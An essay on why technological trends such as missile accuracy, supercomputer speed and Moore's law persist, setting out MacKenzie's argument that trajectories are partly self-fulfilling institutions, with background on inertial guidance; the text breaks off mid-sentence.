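# Technological trends that hold because institutions organize to meet them: missile accuracy, Moore's law and AI scaling

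## What a technological trajectory is

Ballistic missiles grew more accurate for decades. The first American intercontinental missiles, which entered service around 1960, typically missed by a few kilometres, and those of the 1980s by about a hundred metres. Over much the same period, chipmakers doubled the number of components on their best chips every year at first, and later every two years. The growth was so steady that engineers treated it as a rule, Moore's law. Neither trend seems to need a social explanation, because engineers learn from their mistakes, instruments improve, and buyers prefer the better product.

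Economists and sociologists use the term "technological trajectory" for a persistent improvement in a technology along one measure, such as a missile's accuracy or the number of components on a chip. The rising speed of computers and the long replacement of handwork by machines are other examples. These patterns are odd because they continue through many successive designs by different people, often in rival organizations. Missiles could also have become cheaper or easier to maintain. Something kept many people working on the same measure for a generation and, for chips, kept them improving it at a nearly even pace.

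### Natural trajectories and technological paradigms

The idea of a technological trajectory came out of a dispute among economists. Orthodox theory held that firms choose whichever production technology yields the highest profit, which implied that the market could shape technology freely. Critics who drew on the work of Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, replied that no firm could choose that way. One of them, Sidney Winter, argued that trying to do so leads to a regress. A firm must spend money on information to find the most profitable technique. To maximize profit, it should buy only as much information as pays for itself, but working out how much that is takes more information, which also costs money.

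On this view, firms follow routines and rules of thumb while their managers watch a few figures, such as costs or sales. Firms keep their routines as long as these figures are good enough, which Simon called "satisficing". When a figure turns bad, people look for a remedy close to what they already do.

Nelson and Winter (1977) applied this picture of the firm to technical change in *In search of useful theory of innovation*. They used the term "natural trajectory" for a path of improvement that engineers follow as a matter of course. In one of their examples, a chemist who has found a useful drug sensibly looks for a similar compound that works better, then starts the next search from whatever turns up. After thirty years of such searches, the record shows a path of improvement that nobody planned.

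Local search of this kind explains a technology's direction well, since each design resembles the last, but it explains the pace less well. Chemists who look for a better drug among compounds similar to an existing drug may find one next month or not for a decade. Nothing in the mechanism ensures that gains arrive on schedule or that anyone keeps funding the search.

In *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982), the Italian economist Giovanni Dosi addressed why engineers in a field look in some places and ignore others. He borrowed his answer from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science who used the word "paradigm" for the shared model of good work from which scientists learn what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. A technological paradigm is the engineering counterpart, a pattern for solving selected technical problems, based on selected principles from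 natural science and selected materials. A trajectory is the ordinary problem solving that engineers do within the paradigm.

Semiconductors show how a technological paradigm and a trajectory fit together. Once the electronics industry had settled on silicon circuits, the main problem was making the components smaller. Each new generation of engineers inherited that problem along with methods for working on it. Few of those methods would help an engineer who had an idea for a very different kind of circuit. Dosi argues that economic and institutional pressures help select one paradigm from several possible ones, and that the chosen paradigm then defines the trade-offs engineers try to improve.

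### Two meanings of "natural"

Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh who wrote a history of missile guidance, accepts that trajectories are real but objects to calling them "natural". The word can describe what people do as a matter of course, which is how Nelson and Winter used it of the chemist and the drug. But it can also describe what nature produces or dictates, such as water running downhill. People often do things as a matter of course that nature does not dictate, such as driving on the left in Britain.

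The word "trajectory" can make a habitual pattern of technological development sound like a physical process. A person throwing a stone chooses its direction and force, but after that gravity and air resistance determine its path. Applied to technology, the image suggests that people make a choice at the beginning, perhaps when they adopt a paradigm, and that technical forces determine the development from there. MacKenzie thinks that Dosi can sometimes be read this way, for instance where Dosi wrote that an established path shows "a momentum of its own". MacKenzie agrees that there is momentum but not that it belongs to the path itself. Unlike a stone in flight, a missile programme needs money, staff and test flights every year, and somebody has to decide each year to supply them.

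This is probably a fairer criticism of the metaphor than of Dosi's theory as a whole. Cimoli and Dosi describe paradigms and trajectories in terms of the thinking and problem-solving procedures that a technology involves, so people are involved at every step. Still, the wording seems to have done some harm. Dosi had called Moore's law almost a natural law of the industry. When MacKenzie looked through the literature in the early 1990s, he found many economic and sociological studies of the effects of cheap chips, but hardly any on why chips kept improving at that rate.

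### Technological determinism and the social shaping of technology

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own inner logic and that society adapts to it. It combines a claim about causes with a claim about effects, and a person can hold either alone. Someone may believe that cheap chips transformed office work but deny that they were inevitable. The claim about causes is the important one for trajectories. A determinist thinks that missiles became more accurate because guidance technology was going to improve no matter who paid for it, and a diplomat who agrees will take growing accuracy as a given and plan around it. The view has some merit, because neither governments nor markets can shape technology at will, and no budget would have bought a modern microchip in 1950.

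The social shaping of technology is the view that organizations, interests and beliefs influence what a technology becomes as well as how people use it. Its proponents usually look for contingency, meaning a point at which engineers could have built the technology differently, and ask why the engineers chose as they did. If there was never an alternative, the interests of the people involved can't explain the design.

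The historian David Noble applied the method to American machine tools, the lathes and milling machines that cut metal parts. Engineers had two ways to automate them. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made a part once while the machine recorded the motions, which it then repeated. With numerical control, the machine followed a program that could be written away from the shop floor. Noble argued that both might have worked, and that manufacturers preferred numerical control because it took control of the pace of production away from machinists. An engineer who had been central to both systems described the advantage for management in the same terms.

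MacKenzie admired the study but thought that Noble made too much of control and too little of profit. Managers' preference for control did shape the machines, but competition limited its influence, because a firm that pursued control over its workers at the expense of profit would shrink or fail unless something protected it. Military funding protected the American toolmakers, who later lost heavily to Japanese firms that cared less about control.

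Contingency is also hard to see. People who favour a design have every reason to call it technically necessary, and after years of habit, engineers may struggle to imagine another. A trajectory is harder still to examine because it doesn't depend on a single choice. Noble could compare two designs, but missile accuracy resulted from a very large number of small decisions over thirty years, and a social explanation has to account for why most of them favoured greater accuracy.

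### The self-fulfilling prophecy

MacKenzie's answer relies on a concept from the American sociologist Robert Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) introduces it with a story about an invented bank. In 1932 the Last National Bank is flourishing, and it can quickly turn a good part of its assets into cash. By one Wednesday, a rumour has spread that the bank is insolvent. Depositors hurry to withdraw their money before it runs out, the lengthening queues frighten other depositors, and no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. By the end of Thursday the bank has failed, and the rumour, which was false when it started, has become true.

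Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false definition of a situation that prompts new behaviour, which then makes the false belief come true. He contrasted this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which have no effect on its orbit. He also noted that the process is hard to detect, because if a rumour of insolvency closes a bank, whoever started it can cite the closure as proof of having been right all along.

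The depositors in the story don't have to be foolish. Even one who knows the bank is sound has good reason to join the queue if he expects enough others to withdraw their money, because their withdrawals will ruin the bank.

The parable contains a second belief, which is closer to the case of technology. Until that Wednesday the depositors trusted the bank, and Merton says its stability depended on this trust. The trust was justified, in part because so many people shared it. Likewise, an engineer who expects missiles to become more accurate, and works accordingly, need not be wrong at any stage. For trajectories it therefore makes sense to drop Merton's requirement that the belief start out false, and to define a self-fulfilling prophecy as any belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. Sociologists have returned to the idea repeatedly under other names. *Self-Fulfilling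 Prophecies* (2009), a chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, lists several, including one of MacKenzie's.

Real banks have been sturdier than the one in Merton's example. Runs have struck both strong and weak banks, but the strong ones have mostly survived, either with support from other banks or by suspending withdrawals for a time. Typically, only banks already in poor condition have failed. Belief can change the outcome when the facts leave it open, but it has much less effect when they do not, and there is no reason to expect engineers' beliefs to be more powerful than depositors'.

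Another of Merton's examples is close to the history of missiles. Two nations come to believe that war between them is inevitable. Each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own, their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about. Merton also described the opposite, a "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that the prediction fails. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic can fail because it sends drivers onto other roads. Whether a forecast fulfils or defeats itself depends on how people respond to it. MacKenzie claims that technological trajectories last partly because technologists and others believe they will last and act to keep up with them.

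### Conditional regularities and time trends

How much people's beliefs can affect a pattern depends on what kind of pattern it is. Suppose a kilogram of flour makes about 1.4 kilograms of bread, and a bakery has sold a tenth more bread each year for ten years. The flour's yield is a conditional regularity, meaning that a given input produces a given output, and it holds whether or not the baker is working. The growth in sales is a time trend, a pattern of change by date. It lasts only while someone buys more flour and more customers come, so it stops if the baker retires.

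A little notation makes the relation between them exact. Let *x* be the input and let *y* = *f*(*x*) be the output, so that *f* is the conditional regularity. If people supply the amount *x*(*t*) at date *t*, the output at that date is *y*(*t*) = *f*(*x*(*t*)), and its rate of change is

*dy*/*dt* = *f* ′(*x*) × *dx*/*dt*.

The term *f* ′(*x*) is the extra output from a little more input, which in the bakery depends on flour and water. The term *dx*/*dt* is how fast people are adding input, which depends on what they decide and can afford. The slope of a graph of output over time shows only the product of the two. If people stop adding input, *dx*/*dt* is zero and the trend ends, though *f* has not changed. The graph can also hide growing effort, because if *f* ′(*x*) shrinks as *x* grows, the line stays straight only when people add input faster and faster.

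The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar distinction in his criticism of historicism, the belief that history follows laws that can be used to predict its course. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he separated conditional predictions ("if X takes place, then Y will take place") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will take place"). Astronomers can make unconditional prophecies, such as those of eclipses, by combining conditional laws with the information that the conditions hold. They can do so far ahead because the solar system is isolated and repeats itself. Societies are neither isolated nor repetitive, so a trend in human affairs may stop or reverse when the circumstances behind it change, and it needs an explanation before it can be used to forecast. Popper's example of a trend that people confuse with a law was technical progress.

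Popper went on to conclude that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Richard Hudelson objects that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible. Popper's distinction between laws and trends holds even if Hudelson is right. To apply it, a person extending a trend into the future only has to ask who is supplying the input and why they would continue.

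Moore's law is usually stated as a time trend, which gives a date for each doubling but leaves out the money and labour required. The growth of missile accuracy is also a time trend. AI scaling laws are conditional, since they relate a model's prediction error to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. They don't predict how much computation anyone will pay for next year.

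## The claim that a trajectory is a self-fulfilling prophecy

MacKenzie argues in a 1992 essay that the people who decide what to build next know how their technology has been improving and set their goals by the improvement they expect. They aim higher than they might have without that expectation, but are also discouraged from aiming far above it. Over the years, firms build budgets, product plans and careers around the pattern, which gives them reasons to keep it going. MacKenzie concludes that a technological trajectory is an institution, a pattern of conduct that lasts because people expect it to last and have built routines and interests around it. He therefore denies that it has momentum of its own.

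He put a limit on the claim. Many confident predictions about technology turn out false; in the 1960s, for instance, people widely expected airliners to keep getting faster. The material world restricts which patterns can become institutions, and shared belief can't make an unworkable component work. The argument matters most where a technology could improve at different rates or on different measures, and something has to determine which rate or measure it follows.

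### How a designer used the expected trend

MacKenzie's most detailed example is supercomputers, the fastest computers of their day, which weapons laboratories, code breakers and weather bureaus bought for very large calculations. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the business broadly agreed on how quickly these machines would improve. One estimate was a factor of ten every five years, or a doubling about every eighteen months.

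Neil Lincoln, who designed the ETA10 supercomputer for the American company ETA Systems, told MacKenzie how he had settled its basic layout. He began with the speed. The new machine had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor, the Cyber 205. He then asked an expert on microchips how much faster the basic chips were likely to be, and the answer was about four times. The rest had to come from parallelism, which means having several processors work on parts of a calculation at the same time. If *G* is the speed goal and *c* is the gain from faster chips, the factor *r* that parallelism has to supply is

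*r* = *G* / *c* = 10 / 4 = 2.5.

Three processors would not have been enough, because a machine's speed does not rise in proportion to the number of processors. If the ETA10's eight processors delivered only the missing factor of 2.5, each one added, on average, less than a third of the speed it could reach alone.

Lincoln worked in an unusual order, first setting how fast the new machine had to be and then working back to the changes that would get it there. An engineer doing the local search that Nelson and Winter described would try some changes to the old machine and see how fast the result was. Lincoln's plan was for a machine ten times as fast, so if the expert had promised chips eight times as fast, parallelism would have needed to supply a factor of only 1.25, and if the chips had been only twice as fast, a factor of five. At least one way a technology can come to improve at an even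 pace is for the designer to hold the pace fixed and vary the method.

MacKenzie thought that most other supercomputer designers reasoned in much the same way, changing the architecture only when faster components would not give them the speed they needed. Keeping the old architecture was less risky and caused fewer problems of compatibility with existing machines. But he had not yet interviewed Seymour Cray, the best-known designer in the field, or the designers of the Japanese machines, and he left out massively parallel computers, which followed a different tradition. Lincoln's account is therefore good evidence of how one designer chose a goal, but much weaker evidence about an industry.

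### The expected rate as a spur and a limit

According to MacKenzie, Lincoln didn't simply build the fastest machine he could because a higher speed goal made failure more likely and the machine more expensive. Although the customers were rich, few supercomputers sold for more than about $20 million. Designers and their managers used the expected rate to judge which goals were realistic. At Cray Research, the leading manufacturer, the chairman John Rollwagen cancelled a project by the designer Steve Chen because it seemed likely to produce a machine that was too expensive. Chen left and continued his work with money from IBM.

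A sceptic could explain Chen's story without a self-fulfilling prophecy. Rollwagen cancelled the project because it was expensive, and customers' budgets would have limited speeds whatever anyone expected. On this view, the agreed rate was just a good summary of what chips and money allowed, and designers who consulted it learned something true about their market.

The evidence on supercomputers doesn't rule out the sceptic's account, but that account explains only part of what happened. Budgets explain why Lincoln did not aim for a factor of thirty, but not why he rejected a factor of four, which would have been cheaper and safer. According to MacKenzie, designers used the estimates to judge how fast a machine had to be to compete. Each firm was therefore aiming at the speed it thought its rivals would reach.

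### Measures, plans and routines

Computers certainly became faster, though saying so involves choosing a measure of speed. Supercomputer customers all wanted speed but disagreed about what counted as speed, and MacKenzie describes the history of these machines as partly a negotiation over its meaning. A smooth line on a graph depends on people having agreed what to plot. Technological trends also seem to persist more often than they do, because historians tend to study the ones that lasted.

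Chipmaking offers better evidence than supercomputers that whole industries plan around an expected trend. *Technology Roadmapping in der Halbleiterindustrie* (Schubert, 2007), a study of how the chip industry plans its research, reproduces a conference slide by Yan Borodovsky, Intel's head of advanced lithography. According to the slide, the purpose of Moore's law is "to set common Goals", while roadmaps are for debating the path. Lincoln had likewise set the target first and dealt with the means afterwards.

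A passage credited to Disco and van der Meulen (2009) adds that laboratories put in extra effort when a chip looks likely to miss the predicted figure, and that governments pay subsidies to help firms meet it. If this is right, the trend stays on course partly because people notice likely shortfalls and act to prevent them. However, Borodovsky's slide dates from 2006, four decades after Moore's law was proposed, so it can't show that the first chipmakers planned this way.

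The routines that grow around a trend are often dull, which helps explain why they last. Cray Research set its research budget at 15 percent of revenue. When a machine succeeded, revenue rose, and so did the budget for the next machine, without anyone having to argue again for faster computers. Such rules resemble the indicators, rankings and pricing formulas in *How Performativity Works Across Disciplines* (2026), which organize people's behaviour because people use them routinely and without much reflection. But if sales fall, a fixed percentage cuts the research budget just when the firm needs a better product.

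Success can also build on itself in the wider market. MacKenzie drew here on the economists Brian Arthur and Paul David, who studied how adoption brings in money and experience that improve a technology, which then attracts more adopters. A technology may end up the best because it won an early lead that had little to do with its merits. David added that one system can beat its rivals merely because buyers expect it to. But his example was the QWERTY keyboard, and an industry has to settle on a keyboard layout only once, whereas a trajectory continues only if the industry makes the same choice with every new design.

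MacKenzie thinks the expectation that a trend will continue can sustain it by discouraging opposition as well as by increasing effort, which is how people come to sustain trends they dislike. Workers feared that machines would take their jobs or make their skills worthless, and some managers disliked the expense and disruption of installing them. A powerful argument for mechanizing was that other firms and countries would do it anyway, and that a firm that held back would go out of business. Similarly, some people thought accurate missiles were dangerous because they might make a first strike on the other side's forces attractive, but they often felt unable to oppose improvements in accuracy because they assumed no arms control agreement could stop them. MacKenzie thinks this lack of opposition helped make the improvements possible.

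### Barnes on money and institutions

MacKenzie calls a trajectory an institution, drawing on the sociologist Barry Barnes, who argued that self-fulfilling belief is the basis of all social institutions. The sociologist David Bloor, in *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (2016), uses money to explain the idea. He says a metal disc becomes a coin because people regard it as a coin, call it one and treat it as one. Someone who accepts a coin relies on other people to accept it, and they rely on others in turn. Each person's belief is about something real, what everyone else will do, but the beliefs taken together refer to nothing outside themselves. They still have real consequences, since a person with nothing that others will call money may not eat.

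Bloor thinks Merton missed how general his own idea was. Merton looked for self-fulfilling prophecies mainly where they do harm, whereas Barnes sees them as the way institutions ordinarily work.

Money is an awkward model for missiles and microchips. A banknote would stop being money if everybody stopped treating it as money, but a warhead that lands a kilometre from its target has missed, whatever anyone believes. In *Performativity*, the philosopher Uskali Mäki criticizes sociologists in this tradition for blurring constitutive relations with causal ones. General acceptance is part of what makes something money, which is a constitutive relation. But the belief that missiles will become more accurate can only cause accuracy, through budgets, laboratories and test flights, and any of these can fail.

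Another of Bloor's examples suggests how Mäki's distinction makes MacKenzie's claim more precise. Science textbooks often print predicted numbers beside measured ones that never match them exactly, say 1.414 beside 1.418. Thomas Kuhn argued that such tables show students what the profession accepts as "reasonable agreement", and that no standard outside the profession's own practice defines it. An expected rate of improvement can similarly define reasonable progress for engineers. A factor of ten became the mark of a respectable new supercomputer because designers, managers and customers treated it as the mark. Like a coin's status as money, that standard exists because people accept it. But agreement doesn't determine how fast the finished machine runs, and it could not have made the ETA10's eight processors work together. A trajectory is therefore an institution in its targets and routines,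 and engineers still have to build the hardware to find out whether it keeps up.

### How promises become requirements

Harro van Lente, a Dutch researcher, argued in *Promising technology* (1993) that people convert promises into requirements that engineers feel bound to meet. His cases included an electrical insulator, membrane technology and high-definition television. In an unpublished 1989 paper, Arie Rip of the University of Twente had already made essentially the same point about Moore's law as MacKenzie, who came across the paper only after drafting his own essay.

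The conversion usually takes several rounds. Someone who wants funding first makes a vague promise that a technology will be able to do something useful. A sponsor who takes it seriously asks for particulars, so the person seeking funding specifies functions and figures. The sponsor then funds a project to deliver them, and the promise becomes a specification for engineers who never made it. If they partly succeed, the next promise can be more exact. The gap between what people promise and what they are working on may narrow with each round, but it doesn't always.

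This partly explains why it is hard to say who is responsible for a trajectory. The person who made the forecast may have meant it as a guess. By the time an engineer receives it as a design target, a manager has put it in a budget and a rival firm may have adopted it for fear of being left behind. None of these people needs to have believed the forecast firmly.

A promise can also hold back the technology promised. *Dual dynamics of promises and waiting games* describes such cases in nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of molecules. Policy makers were enthusiastic about its general promise, but firms in organic electronics and drug delivery hesitated to invest because nobody had specified what customers would want, and everyone waited for someone else to act first.

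So the mechanism MacKenzie describes needs more than confidence. Lincoln could work from "ten times as fast as the Cyber 205" because it specified a measure and an amount, and because his firm knew who bought supercomputers. An engineer can't calculate anything from a belief that nanotechnology will transform medicine. This is one reason to expect self-fulfilling trends mainly in technologies that already have a settled measure of performance and regular customers.

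### Forecasts that make themselves more or less true

MacKenzie later studied the same problem in finance, where price records make it easier to compare belief with outcome. His book *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006) is about economic models that change the markets they describe. Sociologists call this effect performativity, a term they took from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin. *Counterperformativity*, by MacKenzie and Bamford, recounts a 1956 radio talk in which Austin pointed out that saying "I do" at a wedding is part of getting married, not a report on a marriage.

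MacKenzie distinguished several things that may happen when a model spreads beyond the university. People may simply use it, which he called generic performativity. Their use of it may also make the market behave more like the model, which he called Barnesian performativity after Barnes, or less like it, which he called counterperformativity.

His main case covers all of these. An option is a contract that gives its owner the right to buy or sell something, such as a share, at a fixed price. The Black–Scholes model, published in 1973, gives a formula for what an option should cost. An options exchange opened in Chicago the same year, and at first its prices often differed from the formula's. Traders began to carry sheets of prices calculated from the formula. They bought options priced below those values and sold options priced above them, and market prices moved closer to the model. After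 the stock market crash of October 1987, option prices departed from the formula again. Before the crash, large investors had used option theory to work out how many shares to sell as prices fell. MacKenzie thinks their selling may have made the fall worse. Under the model, a fall of that size is practically impossible.

A technological forecast can work in any of these ways. An engineer may look up the expected speed of next year's chips and do nothing differently. Lincoln used a forecast in a way that helped it come true. A forecast could also help make itself false, if customers who expect a much faster machine next year put off buying one now and leave the manufacturer without the money to develop it.

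The economist Nicolai Foss complains in *Pomo Periscope VI* (2006) that when a theory's predictions fail, its defenders merely label the failure counterperformativity, which he calls ad hoc and suspiciously convenient. If every success counts as one kind of performativity and every failure as another, no evidence could count against the idea.

MacKenzie and Bamford's definition partly answers Foss's complaint. They accept that models fail all the time, and use the word counterperformativity only when using a model produces events that contradict it. The word would cover a forecast that failed because it led customers to postpone purchases, if someone could show that it did, but not a forecast of airliner speed that failed because faster aircraft cost too much to fly. The complaint still applies to anyone who uses the word without tracing the steps from the forecast to the failure.

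### A weak and a strong reading

One can read MacKenzie's claim so weakly that it is trivial or so strongly that it is absurd. *MacKenzie's Engine* (Healy, 2006) describes the same problem in finance. An options exchange can't run without people, so in one sense people "perform" every market, which tells us very little. The strongest reading is that any formula would have come true if people with enough authority had proposed it. MacKenzie calls this the "crude claim" and rejects it. For chips, the weak reading is that they would not improve without chipmakers, and the strong reading is that they would have improved at any rate chipmakers announced.

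Two readings between these extremes are worth testing. The weak reading is that a shared expectation sets the pace and direction of improvement. Without it, the technology would still have improved, but faster or slower, less evenly, or along some other measure. The strong reading is that there would have been no trend without the expectation, because nobody would have had enough reason to pay for the work.

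The ETA10 supports the weak reading. If nobody had expected a tenfold gain, Lincoln could still have put the new chips into the old design and produced a machine about four times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, the chips account for about 60 percent of the planned gain and parallelism for the other 40. Supercomputers would have kept getting faster, though more slowly. But the fourfold gain was itself a forecast about the chip industry, whose engineers were also trying to meet a trend. Removing only the expectation of a tenfold gain may therefore understate the combined effect of all these expectations.

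MacKenzie writes that patterns of technological change persist "in part because" people believe they will, which is the weak reading. He also writes that a trajectory continues because it has become embedded in people's calculations and routines, which sounds stronger. The weak reading is the safer starting point. The strong reading is most plausible for expensive improvements that few people would want for their own sake, such as the last few metres of a missile's accuracy, but even there it needs evidence that the money would otherwise have gone elsewhere.

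Such evidence is scarce. The ideal case would be a technology in which people stopped believing in the trend while demand, money and technical possibilities stayed the same. Supercomputers come close. By the mid-1990s MacKenzie thought that the industry's rule of thumb about speed had weakened, but at about the same time the market for military machines had shrunk and the boundaries between kinds of computer had blurred, so the effect of losing the shared expectation can't be isolated.

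The evidence from economics is also mixed. In a paper comparing finance with the study of social networks, Healy judges the evidence quite good for weaker versions of the performativity thesis but circumstantial for the strong version. *Questioning the performativity thesis* (2009) finds less support in the auctions of the Federal Communications Commission, the American agency that licenses the use of radio frequencies. Influential people put auction theory into practice there, but the paper finds that the auctions did not make the theory true in any meaningful way. It also argues that they are not a convincing example of the weaker kind of performativity.

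### Four questions for each case

A first step in judging how far a trend depends on belief is to identify who wanted it. Firms have a reason to pursue an improvement that millions of customers will pay for, even with no forecast to follow. When the demand comes from a few offices or laboratories, the trend is more vulnerable to people there changing their minds, and it is worth finding out who opposed it and why they failed.

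It also matters who planned by the trend, since many people may know that a technology is improving without basing any decision on it. Design targets, budgets and contracts can show who did, preferably ones written before the outcome was known, because people tend to remember a success as something they planned.

The result also depended on what was physically possible. Chips four times as fast left Lincoln a gap he could hope to close, but if they had been no faster than the old ones, he would have needed a full factor of ten from parallelism. Expectations can influence the result more when engineers have several ways to reach a target, and they have little influence when physics or cost leaves only one way or none.

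Changes in effort or belief usually provide the best evidence of whether a trajectory is a self-fulfilling prophecy. If a trend slows as soon as funding stops, people were sustaining it, but their reason may have been profit or fear rather than the forecast. Showing that the forecast mattered requires a case in which people changed what they were doing because their expectations had changed.

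## How missile accuracy became a goal and was achieved

MacKenzie developed much of his view of technological trajectories by studying nuclear missiles. He drew on 75 interviews for a 1987 paper, *Missile Accuracy*, and gave the full history in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990). Chips have millions of buyers, but only a few military offices wanted accurate nuclear missiles, and only a few laboratories could develop their guidance systems, so MacKenzie could ask many of the main decision-makers why they made their choices.

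### How inertial guidance works

A ballistic missile's engines run for only the first few minutes of its flight. The warhead then coasts for about half an hour, mostly above the atmosphere, so the guidance system has to get the speed and direction right while the engines are burning. In a calculation that leaves out the air and the Earth's rotation, a warhead bound for a target 8,000 kilometres away needs a speed of about 6.8 kilometres per second, and an error of one metre per second moves the point of impact by roughly four kilometres. To land within 100 metres of the target, the warhead has to be within about two centimetres per second of the right speed.

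Inertial guidance does this without radio signals or landmarks. Gyroscopes keep a small platform inside the missile pointing in a fixed direction while the missile turns around it. Accelerometers on the platform measure the push of the engines. They can't register the pull of gravity on a moving missile, so a computer adds that from a mathematical model of the Earth. It then sums the accelerations over time to get the velocity, and sums the velocities to get the position. Along one direction,

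*v*(*t*) = *v*₀ + ∫ *a* *dt* and *x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + ∫ *v* *dt*,

where *a* is the acceleration, *v* the velocity and *x* the position. Every mistake stays in the sum. A constant error *ε* in the acceleration puts the position wrong by ½*εt*² after a time *t*, so an error that is harmless for a minute can ruin an hour's navigation.

Engineers express a missile's accuracy as its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around a target within which half of the warheads are expected to land. The other half land outside it, some of them well outside. If the misses scatter around the target in the usual bell-shaped way, the probability of landing within a distance *r* is

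*P*(*r*) = 1 − 2^(−(*r*/CEP)²).

About 94 percent of warheads then land within two CEPs.

### The dispute over whether it was possible

In the 1940s some eminent physicists thought that no aircraft could navigate this way. George Gamow wrote a paper called "Vertical, Vertical, Who's Got the Vertical?", and the British physicist Patrick Blackett raised similar objections. The physicist Peter Zimmerman (1992), reviewing MacKenzie's book for *Physics Today*, singled out this episode as one other physicists would enjoy.

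An aircraft's navigation system needs to measure horizontal motion, so its accelerometers have to stay level. On the ground, a plumb line shows which way is down. In an accelerating aircraft the line swings, and by Einstein's equivalence principle no instrument sealed inside can separate the effect of gravity from that of acceleration. If the platform holding the accelerometers tilts by a tenth of a degree, they register a small part of gravity as forward acceleration. Uncorrected, this error puts the calculated position off by about 110 kilometres after an hour.

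Gamow and Blackett had the physics right, but a navigation system could calculate the vertical without having to sense it. A plumb line as long as the Earth's radius would always be vertical, because its weight would stay at the centre of the Earth however the aircraft moved. The system imitates such a line. When it calculates that the aircraft has travelled a distance *s*, it turns the platform through the angle *s*/*R*, where *R* is the Earth's radius, which keeps the platform level. A small tilt then makes the platform swing slowly about the true vertical, once every 2π√(*R*/*g*), or about 84 minutes, and the resulting error no longer grows without limit.

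The practical difficulty, gyroscope drift, was worse. A platform that drifts by one degree in an hour puts the position wrong by about 111 kilometres, the length of one degree on the Earth's surface. Even Charles Stark Draper, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the leading American advocate of inertial navigation, estimated in 1947 that gyroscopes had to improve a hundredfold or a thousandfold. It was reasonable at the time to doubt that this could be done.

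### Draper's laboratory and its sponsors

Draper had made his name with gunsights. In 1939 anti-aircraft gunners had to judge how far ahead of an aircraft to aim, and they couldn't cope with fast ones. We Hack the Moon (2019), a history of the laboratory's work, describes how Draper mounted a computing box the size of a shoebox on the gun. Gyroscopes in the box measured how fast the gunner was turning to follow the aircraft, and the sight adjusted the aim. After the war, military officers knew Draper for gyroscopes that worked.

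Draper needed that reputation, because nobody would pay to make an instrument a thousand times better for a system that might be impossible. MacKenzie treats winning support as part of the engineering. He argues that until Draper and his rivals made self-contained navigation believable, the armed forces needed it only as they needed anti-gravity, which would have been useful but which they didn't expect anyone to build. Draper taught officers at MIT, some of whom went on to manage guidance programmes. In 1953 he flew from Massachusetts to Los Angeles in a bomber guided by inertial navigation. An informal network of Air Force officers and engineers, nicknamed the "guidance mafia", pressed for inertial systems from inside the service.

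The main competitor to inertial guidance was radio guidance, in which ground stations tracked the missile and radioed corrections to it. Radio guidance was more accurate at first, but an enemy could jam the signals or bomb the stations. The Air Force was the service most interested in accuracy, but it eventually chose inertial guidance because that was harder to attack.

For the next three decades Draper's laboratory refined one basic design, the floated gyroscope. Its spinning wheel sits in a sealed can that floats in a dense liquid. The liquid supports nearly all the can's weight, so the bearings cause very little of the friction that makes a gyroscope drift. The engineers looked for ever smaller sources of error, such as uneven temperature or a speck of dust, and assembled the instruments in clean rooms. They changed materials and bearings but kept the float. This was the local search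 that Nelson and Winter described, and a goal had fixed its direction in advance.

In 1957 the laboratory began work on guidance for Polaris, the Navy's first submarine-launched ballistic missile, and on a system that floated the whole platform as a sphere instead of holding it in a mechanical frame. The guidance unit of the Air Force's MX missile, which entered service in 1986, came from the second project. The laboratory, now called Draper, had separated from MIT in 1973 to become an independent nonprofit (Draper, 2023). The manufacturer, Northrop, struggled to mass-produce the MX unit, a ball made largely of beryllium, but the missile's average miss was under 100 metres at a range of 8,000 kilometres. If the first intercontinental missiles missed by about three kilometres, the miss had halved roughly every five years.

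### What was holding accuracy back

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power, used the term "reverse salient" for the part of a growing technological system that lags behind the rest. Soldiers use it for a stretch of an advancing front line that has fallen behind. A reverse salient becomes a "critical problem" when engineers restate it as something they can solve. For example, early direct-current power stations needed a lot of expensive copper to send electricity far, and work on that problem led some engineers to alternating current.

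Draper's career looks like a good example, with drift as the reverse salient and the floated gyroscope as the answer to the critical problem. But someone has to decide which part of the system is lagging, and the engineers who built missiles disagreed about it. One reason lies in the arithmetic. Independent errors combine as squares, so if guidance contributes an error *σ*₁ and everything else contributes *σ*₂, the total is

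*σ* = √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²).

Suppose guidance contributes 300 metres of error and everything else contributes 100. If the two are independent, the total is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 316 metres. Halving the guidance error reduces the total to 180 metres, while halving the other errors reduces it only to 304. An engineer who believes these figures will work on gyroscopes and accelerometers. Another who thinks guidance is already the smaller error will work on how the warhead falls through the atmosphere, or on better maps of the Earth's gravity. Engineers can't observe the separate errors directly in flight, so they estimate them with models that can be wrong.

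Laboratories also disagreed about what counted as a solution. Engineers at Kearfott, a company that made guidance equipment, proposed accepting some drift and correcting for it by sighting a star during the flight. A star sight also helps with an error peculiar to submarines. Unlike a silo, which has a fixed, surveyed position, a submarine's exact position and heading at launch aren't known. Many people in Draper's tradition preferred a sealed system with better gyroscopes, and some feared that a telescope would add another part that could fail. The proposal was also awkward for the Navy because separate branches managed the submarine's navigation and the missile's guidance, and a star sight would use the guidance system to correct for navigation errors.

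Hughes's concept of the reverse salient therefore works best after people have agreed on a goal. If the only targets are cities, a missile that misses by a kilometre is accurate enough, so its guidance is not a reverse salient and engineers can work on its range or reliability instead.

### Why the Air Force wanted accuracy and the Navy did not

At first the Air Force didn't need much accuracy either. The hydrogen bomb had made intercontinental missiles attractive in the 1950s because its explosion was large enough to make up for a miss of several kilometres. In the 1960s the Air Force became more interested in "counterforce", meaning attacks on the other side's nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union began to keep its missiles in underground concrete silos.

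A silo survives unless a warhead explodes close to it. If *L* is the distance within which a given explosion destroys the silo, the chance that one warhead succeeds is about

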